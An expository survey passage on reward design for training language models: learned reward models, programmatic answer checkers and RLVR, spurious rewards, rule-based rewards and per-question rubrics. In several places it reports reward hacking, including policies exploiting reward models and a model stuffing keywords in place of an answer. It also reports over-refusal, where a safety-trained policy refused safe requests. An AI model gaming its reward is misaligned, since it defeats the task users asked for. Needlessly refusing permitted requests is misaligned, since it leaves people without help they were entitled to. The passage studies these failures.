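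This is good evidence that a learned reward can work outside the kind of text it was trained on, but the two tasks were similar. Reddit posts and news articles differ in subject and style, but both tasks were summarisation, and the same researchers defined what a good summary was. The human-written news summaries were also a weak baseline, because labelers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its human-written summary. The smaller reward model, which did nearly as well as the larger one on edited summaries, matched the labelers' preferences in only 62.4% of the news comparisons.

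### Accuracy away from the training data

The main objection to learned rewards is that they are reliable only on text similar to their training data. A reward model is trained on a limited set of outputs but scores any text, without indicating when that text is unlike its training data. Stiennon and colleagues raised this worry about their own model, which was trained on a fairly narrow range of summaries, and found that optimizing a policy too strongly against it made the summaries worse.

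In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of accuracy directly. They built reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained them on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. They tested the reward models on new pairs from the same dataset, on those pairs after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish, and on pairs from mathematics and code. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better output gets the higher score, so guessing gives 0.50.

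| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, as in training | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |

The ordinary reward model described above misranked about 25% of chat pairs. Paraphrasing or translating the answers, which was meant to preserve their meaning, raised the error rate to 34%. In mathematics and code, the error rate was 38%. Models that Razin and colleagues trained only on mathematics did no better than chance in other domains.

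An *implicit reward model* is a language model trained on the same comparisons with the same loss as an ordinary reward model, but without a separate scoring part. Its score for an output is β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which measures how much more likely the model is to write that output than it was before training. Implicit reward models did worse than ordinary ones on chat and better on mathematics and code.

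The mathematics pairs may be harder than the other two sets, which could lower their figure in the first column, but they can't have been too hard for models of this size. The implicit models in the second column started from the same language models, learned from the same comparisons and got 0.720 on those pairs. The ordinary reward models seem to have failed to use something that the underlying language models could have supplied, though Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

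Their mathematics does show what a single comparison teaches an ordinary reward model. If the hidden representations stay fixed during training, a small update on a pair where people chose A over B changes the score of some other output by

change in r = η g ⟨h, h_A − h_B⟩

where η is the size of the step, *g* is the strength of the correction from the earlier table, and *h*, h_A and h_B are the hidden representations of the three outputs. The angle brackets stand for multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results.

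A simplified hidden representation might have only two numbers, the first for a friendly tone and the second for correct arithmetic. If the chosen output in a chat comparison is (2, 1) and the other is (1, 1), the difference is (1, 0), and the update raises the score of every output in proportion to its friendliness. A correct mathematical answer at (1, 2) and a wrong one at (1, 0) both go up by the same amount, so the update does nothing to separate the right answer from the wrong one. Real representations have thousands of unlabeled numbers, but a reward model trained on chat can go wrong in mathematics in the same way.

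The formula also explains why rewording a reply can have little effect on its score, since a paraphrase should have nearly the same hidden representation as the original. Razin and colleagues confirmed this in a simple case. They trained reward models to score replies that agree with a statement above replies that disagree, then tested them on reworded versions of the replies. The ordinary reward models ranked every reworded pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly because their scores depend on the particular words.

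Real chatbot answers are much less tidy, as the fall from 0.752 to 0.665 shows. *reWordBench* (2025), from Meta, found that leading reward models became much less accurate after even minor changes that should not have affected which answer was better. Some did much worse than guessing, which means the change had reversed their ranking of many pairs. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust, including to other kinds of change. Policies that used the more robust model produced the better output in up to 59% of comparisons with policies that used an ordinarily trained one.

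### Reward models in 2026

Newer reward models are more accurate, but their accuracy still varies considerably between domains. *DualEval* (2026) tested one public and one proprietary reward model on pairs of answers for which people had picked a clear winner. The proprietary model predicted the winner 87.5% of the time in mathematics and 73.9% in coding, compared with 70.8% and 57.3% for the public model. With only 195 coding pairs, the public model's 57.3% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Both models did better in mathematics than on general requests, which suggests that accuracy depends on how clear the better answer is in a domain, as well as on how far the domain is from the training data.

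A reward model that can pick out correct answers may also fail to pick out the one that suits the person asking. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models for this. For each of 1,097 questions, language models wrote four answers in different styles and, for each answer, a version of the request that it fitted. For example, one version is a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another is for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. The best reward model, an 8-billion-parameter one from Skywork, gave the fitting answer the higher score in 70.0% of pairs. It scored 73% in chat and 66% on mathematics and coding questions, where the researchers had checked the answers for correctness. It ranked the fitting answer first among the four only about half the time.

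Two datasets meant to measure the same quality can also differ enough that gains on one don't fully carry over to the other. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained a small reward model on human comparisons, used it to label more pairs, and trained a larger model on those labels. With harmlessness comparisons from the company Anthropic, the larger model was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than the smaller one on new pairs from the same dataset, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another harmlessness dataset. In some other cases, the larger model did worse than the smaller one on the new dataset despite doing well on the original.

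Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset distorts hidden representations that would have been useful elsewhere, so they added a penalty for changing those representations from their state before training. With UltraFeedback as the training data, the penalty raised the larger model's lead on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons from 0.60 to 4.41 points. This is consistent with the study by Razin and colleagues, where the underlying language models were more useful in mathematics than the reward models made from them. Even with the penalty, one of the models scored 2.61 points below its teacher on a dataset it had not been trained on.

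Law is a harder test because it has its own vocabulary and a good answer depends on particular statutes. For *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions, mostly about Chinese law. They compared reward models with general-purpose language models that read both answers and chose one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, one of the general-purpose models, chose correctly 86.9% of the time. The best learned reward model of the kind described here, the same Skywork model that led the style test, reached 78.1%.

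Much of that gap is down to size. A fairer comparison is between a reward model and the language model it was made from. Qwen3-8B, the starting point for the Skywork model, scored 75.7% when asked to choose, so training on general comparisons had added about 2.5 points. An older Skywork model scored 67.0%, and the language model behind it 67.4%. In that case, training on a large number of general comparisons had brought no benefit in law at all. (The test may lean slightly towards general-purpose models, because one of them did much of the first scoring before people checked the pairs.)

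Huang and colleagues also checked whether these differences mattered when choosing between answers. A small language model wrote four answers to each legal question, and each reward model picked one. The answers picked by the older Skywork model averaged 50.9 across two legal tests, about the same as the 51.0 from generating a single answer. Those picked by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 54.3. Each test supplied only 50 questions, but the reward models ranked in almost the same order as in the main comparison.

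The obvious remedy is to collect comparisons in the new domain. Huang and colleagues built 39,000 legal comparisons, using GPT-5.2 to score answers against references, and trained reward models on them. The reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, reached 72.6% accuracy, up from 65.8% when Qwen2.5-7B was just asked to choose the better answer. The one built on Qwen3-8B reached 73.0%, which was worse than asking Qwen3-8B to choose (75.7%). Training Qwen3-8B to write out a judgment before choosing raised its accuracy to 79.0%.

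Huang and colleagues improved the stronger models more by showing them the reference answer, without any training. Qwen3-8B then chose correctly 82.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 went from 86.9% to 91.8%. The older Qwen2.5-7B reached 71.1%, slightly below its score after training. The benefit was greatest on tasks with a definite answer, such as recalling a statute or predicting a sentence, and smaller or absent in legal drafting.

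## Checking answers by program

When a question has one definite answer, as in some of those legal tasks, a developer can replace the judge with a program that compares the policy's answer with the reference. The program can determine from the reference whether the answer is correct, which a learned reward model can only predict.

An answer checker needs no human comparisons between outputs. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes this as the method's main appeal. Wu adds that training without a reward model is simpler and usually more stable. The *DeepSeek-R1* team saw great potential in this kind of training for any task a checker can evaluate, however hard the task is for people, but did not extend this claim to tasks such as writing, where a reliable check is difficult to build.

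### From an output to a reward

Suppose the reference answer to a probability question is 1/2, and the policy writes a page of reasoning that ends with 0.5. The checker first has to find the answer in the text, so developers usually tell the policy to put it in a box or after a marker. For GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, the training library XTuner offers a strict and a flexible method. The strict method accepts only a number that follows four hash signs. The flexible method takes the last number in the text, so it would extract 12 instead of 3 from an answer that ends "each person gets 3 of the 12 apples". Math-Verify, a widely used checker, tries a series of search patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, it starts with the last match, according to its documentation as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms.

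Next, the checker puts the answer into a standard form. The checker in *Omni-R1* (2026), for instance, removes differences in spacing and punctuation and strips phrases such as "Answer is". It can then compare the result with the reference in several ways:

| Comparison | Method | 1/2 and 0.5 | 2(x + 1) and 2x + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| String | Compare the characters | No match | No match |
| Numeric | Work out both values and allow a small difference | Match | Not possible, because *x* has no value |
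| Symbolic | Subtract one expression from the other and simplify | Match | Match |

The policy's correct answer of 0.5 therefore earns 0 under a string comparison and 1 under the other two. The choice of comparison can depend on which software is installed. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a reward function for the MATH collection of competition problems that compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed and as strings otherwise. A more elaborate string method can still reject correct answers. When Xin rewrote correct answers between fraction and decimal form, a normaliser descended from DeepSeekMath's code rejected 25.4% of them.

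Many checkers therefore try several comparisons in turn. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes one that looks for an exact string match and uses Math-Verify's fuller comparison only if that fails. *When2Think* (2026) combines Math-Verify with a second checker, which works out whether the answer is a number, a matrix or an inequality before choosing how to compare it. Numeric comparison needs some tolerance, or 0.33333 would not match 1/3, but this can let wrong answers through. One checker that Xin tested allows a difference of one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000.

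### Running code and checking format

For code, the checker runs the policy's program on prepared inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The accuracy of the reward depends on the tests. If the task is to write a function that returns the larger of two numbers, a function that always returns the second number passes the test (2, 3) but fails (5, 1), so a checker that used only the first test would reward a wrong program.

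A program can check a database query in a similar way, by running it and comparing the rows it returns with those from a correct query. *Think2SQL* (Papicchio, Cagliero and colleagues, 2025) uses two versions of this check as a reward. The strict version gives 1 for identical results and 0 otherwise. The other gives partial credit, averaging three measures of how closely the columns and rows agree. In one example, the policy's query returns an unwanted column of surnames and, because it lacks a filter, too many rows. The three measures are 0.5, 1 and 0.4, which average 0.63.

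The rest of the reward concerns layout:

R = 0.85 × (query score) + 0.10 × (format score) + 0.05 × (tag score)

The format score is 1 if the output consists of tagged reasoning followed by a tagged query, and the tag score adds 0.25 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once. With perfect layout, the faulty query gets 0.15 under the strict version and 0.69 with partial credit. Partial credit matters most when every query in a group would otherwise fail. Training with partial credit raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a standard test from 47.6% to 56.1%, about level with a 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

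DeepSeek-R1 gave format much more weight. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally. Because that model had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, the team added a reward for DeepSeek-R1 equal to the share of words in the intended language, so 90 such words out of 100 earned 0.9. This slightly reduced the model's performance, but the team kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read.

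### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (2024) named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Others had already used answer matching to improve mathematics alone. Lambert's team made it the last stage in training a general chatbot and added instructions that a program can check. The reward was 10 if an output passed the check and 0 if it did not, minus a KL penalty. The training set had about 30,000 prompts from GSM8K, MATH and a set of instructions modelled on the IFEval test.

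| Test | 8B model, before | 8B model, after | 70B model, before | 70B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Average of all tests | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The gains were small and mostly limited to the skills the checkers covered. They may also be slightly overstated, because Lambert and colleagues saved many versions of the 8-billion-parameter model during training and picked the one that did best on MATH and IFEval. The model's average safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

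Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a learned reward model's score to the GSM8K check. The check alone gave better results, and the combined reward seemed to add noise. They still used a general reward model to initialize PPO's value network, because training went best that way.

DeepSeek-R1 applied the method to a stronger model and trained it for much longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not start by imitating worked solutions. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit such models, and because a reward model needs retraining as the policy changes, which takes a lot of computation and complicates training.

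The team did use learned reward models for general requests. They trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another language model had compared. The final stage of training lasted 1,700 steps, and the team used these rewards only for the last 400 because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Over that stage, the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The fixed rules had already produced most of their gains in mathematics, and chat improved once the training included rewards suited to it.

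In September 2026, Xin called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the dominant method for training models in mathematical reasoning after pretraining. Verma lists it as one of three main kinds of post-training, alongside imitating examples and learning from preferences.

### Counting words on request

Keyword rules are still used in this kind of training because people sometimes ask for particular words. If a user asks for a reply that uses a certain word three times, counting the word is the right check. Counting "each" and "total", however, did not show whether an answer divided the apples correctly.

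IFEval, the best-known test of such instructions, has 541 prompts and 25 types of check, including word counts and required keywords, according to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025). By 2025 even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models too closely on those 25 types. They built IFBench, which has 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

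Pyatkin and colleagues then tested whether training on some checks helps a model pass others. They wrote 29 more types of check for training, combined them with the 25 from IFEval, and attached several at a time to ordinary requests. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 checkpoint that preceded the RLVR stage.

| Test | Before | Trained on checks | Trained on checks and a reward model |
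|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (types used in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench (new types) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval (general chat) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Training on the checks did help with new ones, but much less than with familiar ones. The failure rate fell by more than half on IFEval, from about 19% to 8%, but only by about a quarter on IFBench, from about 75% to 55%. One of the new types, which requires a keyword at a given position in a given sentence, is also on the training list. Others are close variants of training types, such as including ten palindromes instead of one.

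Even for a familiar check, training transferred only partly when the numbers changed. Models trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences, and similarly shifted ranges for other checks, did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better. Training on more types of check, and on more checks per prompt, also helped.

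Pyatkin and colleagues also used the same prompts and checks to make pairs of passing and failing outputs, and trained a model to prefer the passing ones. Compared with this preference training, rewarding the policy's own outputs gave a much better IFEval score (89.65 against 79.67) but only a slightly better one on IFBench (30.6 against 29.3). Most of the advantage was therefore on constraint types the model had trained on. The best IFBench results, around 54, came from models that wrote out their reasoning before answering.

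The drop in general chat shows that the checks did not test whether an output answered the request. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required the word "interview" at least five times, four other keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The trained model repeated the five keywords in bold over and over and never mentioned the flowers. When GPT-4.1 judged how well outputs answered the request with the extra requirements removed, it preferred those from before training.

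Pyatkin and colleagues addressed this by adding a learned reward model. An output that passed a check gained 1 more point if the reward model scored it above 7 and lost 0.5 points otherwise. With a check worth 1 point, a good answer would get 2 points and a string of keywords would get 0.5. This restored most of the chat score but eliminated about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench.

In Tülu 3, adding a reward model had made mathematics training worse. The two results are compatible. In mathematics, a correct final answer is most of what the user needs, so a reward model has little to add. A keyword count checks only a small part of a request, so something else has to judge the rest.

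### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that this training can greatly improve a model's accuracy even when the reward has no connection to the known answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with five different rewards and tested it on 500 MATH problems. Its accuracy before training was 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
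|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, half the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The result weakens the common argument that a new reward is good because a model's test scores rose after training on it. Here, scores rose by 21.4 points with a reward that contained no information.

Shao and colleagues traced the effect of random rewards to the limit that GRPO places on each update. Random rewards push a token's probability up about as often as down, so the pushes should cancel out, but the limit upsets this balance for tokens that are already likely. With a 20% limit, GRPO stops rewarding changes that take a token at 0.90 below 0.72 or above 1.08. No probability can exceed 1, so the limit cuts off only downward pushes, which on balance makes the likely token more likely still.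 For a token at 0.10, both the upper and lower limits can apply. When Shao and colleagues removed the effect of the limit, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although results in single runs still rose or fell by chance.

Strengthening what a model already tends to do helps only if the tendency is good. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training on any of the five rewards soon raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. On average, questions where the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of the improvement.

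A rule that checked for a single keyword had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues rewarded any answer that contained the string "python". After 20 training steps, more than 99% of the model's answers used code, and its mathematics scores had risen. Other model families gained little from this reward. Simply making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%, but the same opening cut a Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

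Rewarding wrong answers probably works differently. Shao and colleagues suggested that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them was largely sound. To earn the reward, the policy also had to end with an answer the checker could find, so the reward was partly for format.

In defense of answer checkers, these gains depend on the model and the test. Random and wrong rewards nearly always failed to improve Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models. On AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than any of the models' training data, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Unlike the other rewards, rewarding correct answers led the model to use more code at first and then less as it got better at reasoning in words. In the February 2026 revision of their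 paper, Shao and colleagues say that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models need not reflect real improvement in ability.

Later studies disagree about what causes the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes them to contamination, meaning that test questions had been in the model's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Its tests treat any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from memory. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training questions that its researchers believed were not already in Qwen2.5-Math's training data. They found that random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, and that narrowing this spread can also make the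 model settle on poor solutions.

A random reward is still no substitute for a correct one, but these results affect how much credit a checker deserves for a gain. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and rewards for correct answers raised it by 15.3, so a gain of that size on that model is weak evidence that the reward itself was good. DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained 62.3 points on the same contest, with a different base model and far longer training. Using one good habit more often is unlikely to explain a gain that large, although the DeepSeek-R1 team also concluded that much of the potential was already in the model before training.

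## Written rules applied by a language model

A keyword check could not detect that the flower-shop reply never mentioned flowers, though any reader would have noticed at once. Written rules fall between fixed rules and learned reward models because a language model reads the reply and applies them. Supporters hope that written rules can be as explicit as fixed rules while gaining some of a reward model's sensitivity to meaning. That depends on the wording of the rules and how reliably the model applies them.

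*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, which had 23 fairly specific rules, such as bans on threats and on financial advice. Each rule was short enough to understand on its own. People first tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule, then recorded whether it had. The researchers used these labels to train a single reward model that takes a conversation and a rule and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke the rule. People who tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

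*Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, used broader rules and no human labels for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, many of them about harm in general. One was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". For each pair of outputs, the software drew a principle at random and a language model chose the output that fitted it better. Bai and colleagues then trained an ordinary reward model on 182,831 of these choices, along with human comparisons for helpfulness. They described their selection of principles as ad hoc.

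Glaese and colleagues tested whether specific rules work better than a general one. They had people judge the same conversations both ways. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, raters' agreement on whether a conversation broke any specific rule was 0.53, compared with 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general. A reward model that considered each rule separately gave a violating conversation a higher risk score than a harmless one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model that learned only a general label. (The two models also differed in how they produced their scores, so the wording of the rules may not explain the whole gap.)

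However, specific rules leave gaps. When people looked for harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that no rule covered. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that one general principle could partly replace a long list of specific ones, and concluded that both kinds are useful.

### How OpenAI's rule-based rewards work

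Mu and colleagues chose very specific rules because, they argued, a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. Human annotators have the same freedom when their instructions are incomplete. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators who ranked replies about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. A reward model can learn such a preference from the rankings, and removing it may require new rankings, whereas a developer can change a written rule by editing a sentence. The rules for these replies avoid the hotline problem by discouraging any list of resources, but this also withholds a working number from users in the United States.

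The method starts from 21 *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about an output, such as whether it contains a short apology, states an inability to comply, or criticises the user's request or values. A second set of rules ranks combinations of propositions according to the request. A request for criminal advice calls for a brief apology and a refusal. A user who expresses thoughts of self-harm should get a gentler refusal that acknowledges their feelings. A safe request should get an answer, so a refusal counts as a fault.

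The grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an output. The software then multiplies the relevant probabilities to estimate how well the output fits each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. If a refusal has probabilities of 0.9 for apologising, 0.9 for refusing clearly and 0.1 for being non-judgmental, the product for the ideal class is about 0.08, before the software scales the five classes to add up to 1. One serious fault can therefore keep an output out of the ideal class.

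All these probabilities enter the total reward as features:

R_total = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_N φ_N

R_rm is the score from a learned reward model, here trained only on helpfulness. Each φ is one of the probabilities and each *w* is its weight. There are 18 to 23 weights, depending on the type of response the request calls for.

Suppose a user asks for a computer virus and the policy produces three outputs. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity only three propositions count, with weights of +2, −2 and −3.

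| Output | Reward model | Refuses (+2) | Judgmental (−2) | Disallowed content (−3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.80 |
| Judgmental refusal | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Working virus | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.85 |

The polite refusal gets 1.0 + 1.90 − 0.10 = 2.80. The judgmental refusal gains the same amount for refusing but loses 1.80 for its tone, so it ranks second. The reward model alone would rank the three outputs in the opposite order, because someone who wants a virus would find the output that provides it most helpful.

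The weights have to be large enough to overrule the reward model where the policy requires it. Mu and colleagues fitted them on comparisons that no person had to rank. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four outputs to order. For a request that called for a refusal, these might be one perfect refusal, two with randomly chosen faults and one with disallowed content. The written policy already determines which is better. The fitting procedure then minimised a *hinge loss* over pairs of outputs:

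loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

The loss is zero once the better output leads by at least 1. In the example, the polite refusal leads the judgmental one by 1.20, so the pair adds nothing to the loss. If the weight for judgmental language were only −1, the totals would be 2.85 and 2.50 and the loss would be 0.65, which would push the weight further below zero. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop. The rules also helped to check whether the made-to-order outputs had the intended faults, so if the grader misread a proposition, the error could affect both the examples and the reward.

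### Results against human feedback

Mu and colleagues compared three policies, each roughly the size of GPT-4. One had only helpfulness training, one also learned from human rankings of replies to the safety prompts, and one used the written rules. Research team members judged the outputs without knowing which policy had produced them.

| Training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
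|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety rankings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the first two columns with equal weight. The written rules scored highest, mainly because the policy trained on human rankings refused 15% of safe requests, such as one asking how to steal a base in baseball. A developer who cared far more about disallowed content than about needless refusals could still reasonably prefer that policy.

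The lead over the helpfulness-only policy is small enough to be chance, since the standard errors are 0.7 and 0.8 points. A larger test on 790 unsafe requests from public chatbot conversations separates the two more clearly. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, rated 85.7% of the helpfulness-only policy's outputs safe, compared with 95.2% for the policy trained with written rules. The policy trained with human rankings was again the safest, at 98.8%.

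That policy was a second attempt. The first refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal among their low-ranked outputs, so the reward model was trained on too few examples of a refusal being wrong. The researchers discovered this after training and corrected the data by adding refusals. A written rule penalises such a refusal the first time the policy produces one. This is evidence that written rules are quicker to correct, but it is weaker evidence about human judgment itself, because the annotators' choices were reasonable and the problem was the balance of examples.

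Written rules also needed less human labelling. Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 completions, the same number they had labelled for the grader. A medium-sized policy reached an F1 of 81.5 with this smaller set, compared with 94.1 with written rules. The comparison is rough because different people labelled the two sets.

The method needs a capable grader. Across four graders of increasing size, average accuracy on the hand-labelled completions rose from 43.8% to 68.1%, 74.8% and 93.6%. The questions were yes-or-no, so the smallest grader did worse than random guessing. Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer safe requests. The largest grader's accuracy still varied by question. It was 99.6% on threatening language but 82.9% on whether a response was complete and accurate, which is hard to judge without knowing the answer. These figures may be somewhat high because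 the researchers also tuned the grader's instructions on these completions.

According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the method since it launched GPT-4.

### A rubric for every prompt

One list of propositions can cover all refusals because good refusals are similar. Good answers to medical questions have less in common, so researchers began writing a separate rubric for each question. *EvoRS* (2026) traces this development from broad principles to rubrics for single requests, and then to rubrics that change during training.

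*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), reports a proof that for any finite, fixed list of criteria, there is some true measure of quality that is uncorrelated with the list's scores. The proof shows that such cases are possible, but not how often they arise in practice.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, working from a reference answer to each. Every rule is essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The simplest reward is the weighted share of rules that the output meets:

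reward = (sum of the weights of the rules met) / (sum of all weights)

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 to begin with, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has seven rules:

| Rule | Type | Weight |
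|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps and then the lower dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | Important | 0.7 |
| Says what the base deficit means | Optional | 0.3 |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The weights add up to 5.3. Suppose an answer applies the formula, uses the data correctly and interprets the base deficit, but then recommends the full 780. It meets rules worth 2.0 of the 5.3, so it scores 0.38, although its dose is five times the recommended one. Under GRPO, this answer would still rank below a safer one in the same group. But if every answer in the group recommended 780, training would reinforce the best presented of them.

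Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up separate checks. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and compared it with one trained on 1-to-10 scores from a grader that had no rubric. In relative terms, the model trained with the rubric scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic rules, such as requiring a concise response, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

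A smaller experiment, with training questions from HealthBench itself, separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| What the grader had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and the output only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
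| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone and a rubric alone each added about 8 points, and together they added 12. Much of a good rubric's benefit may therefore come from knowledge of the right answer. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics written by physicians, so training on rubrics prepares a model for that kind of scoring. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini was the grader in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond has neither problem, and the gain there was much smaller.

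In this experiment, rubrics written by people were no better than those a model had written from a reference answer. Chen and colleagues, however, report that replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised graders' accuracy by an average of 27% across 1,147 difficult comparisons. The model-written rubrics in that study favoured surface features such as format and length, and missed unstated requirements such as whether a task was feasible. In another study they cite, carelessly generated rubrics were worse than none, cutting GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing the better answer from 55.6% to 42.9%.

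### Rules drawn from people's choices

When people can't state the rule behind their choices, a language model may be able to state it for them. In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) gave 256 pairs of chatbot answers from UltraFeedback to DeepSeek-R1, told it which answer in each pair was preferred, and asked it to reason out why. The model then extracted rules from its own reasoning and merged those that overlapped, which left 1 to 2% of the original number.

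During training, a smaller model with 8 billion parameters checked each output against every rule. Wang and Xiong multiplied the share of rules met by 10, subtracted 7.5 to put it on a scale similar to the reward model's score, and added the result to that score. An output that met 80% of the rules thus gained 0.5, and one that met 60% lost 1.5.

The combined reward raised the policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 to 21.6%, compared with 16.8% for the best version without rules. Without the length correction, the lead was smaller, at 18.6% against 16.8%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, rules from a separate set of human judgments improved the second-turn score from 7.38 to 7.83, while the first-turn score fell from 7.98 to 7.88.

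Part of the gain may come from Wang and Xiong's hand-written instruction that the grader accept an output only if it was concise and followed the rule. The grader was also inconsistent. When they repeated the same check 100 times with random sampling, the more common answer came up about 83% of the time on average, where 50% would mean an even split. Averaging over many rules should reduce this variation, but it would not remove a mistake that the grader made every time.

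### Qualities that resist a checklist

Mu and colleagues warned that their method would be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a high-quality essay. A grader can look for each part of a good refusal separately, but it is less clear what the parts of a good essay are, or whether readers would agree on which essays have them.

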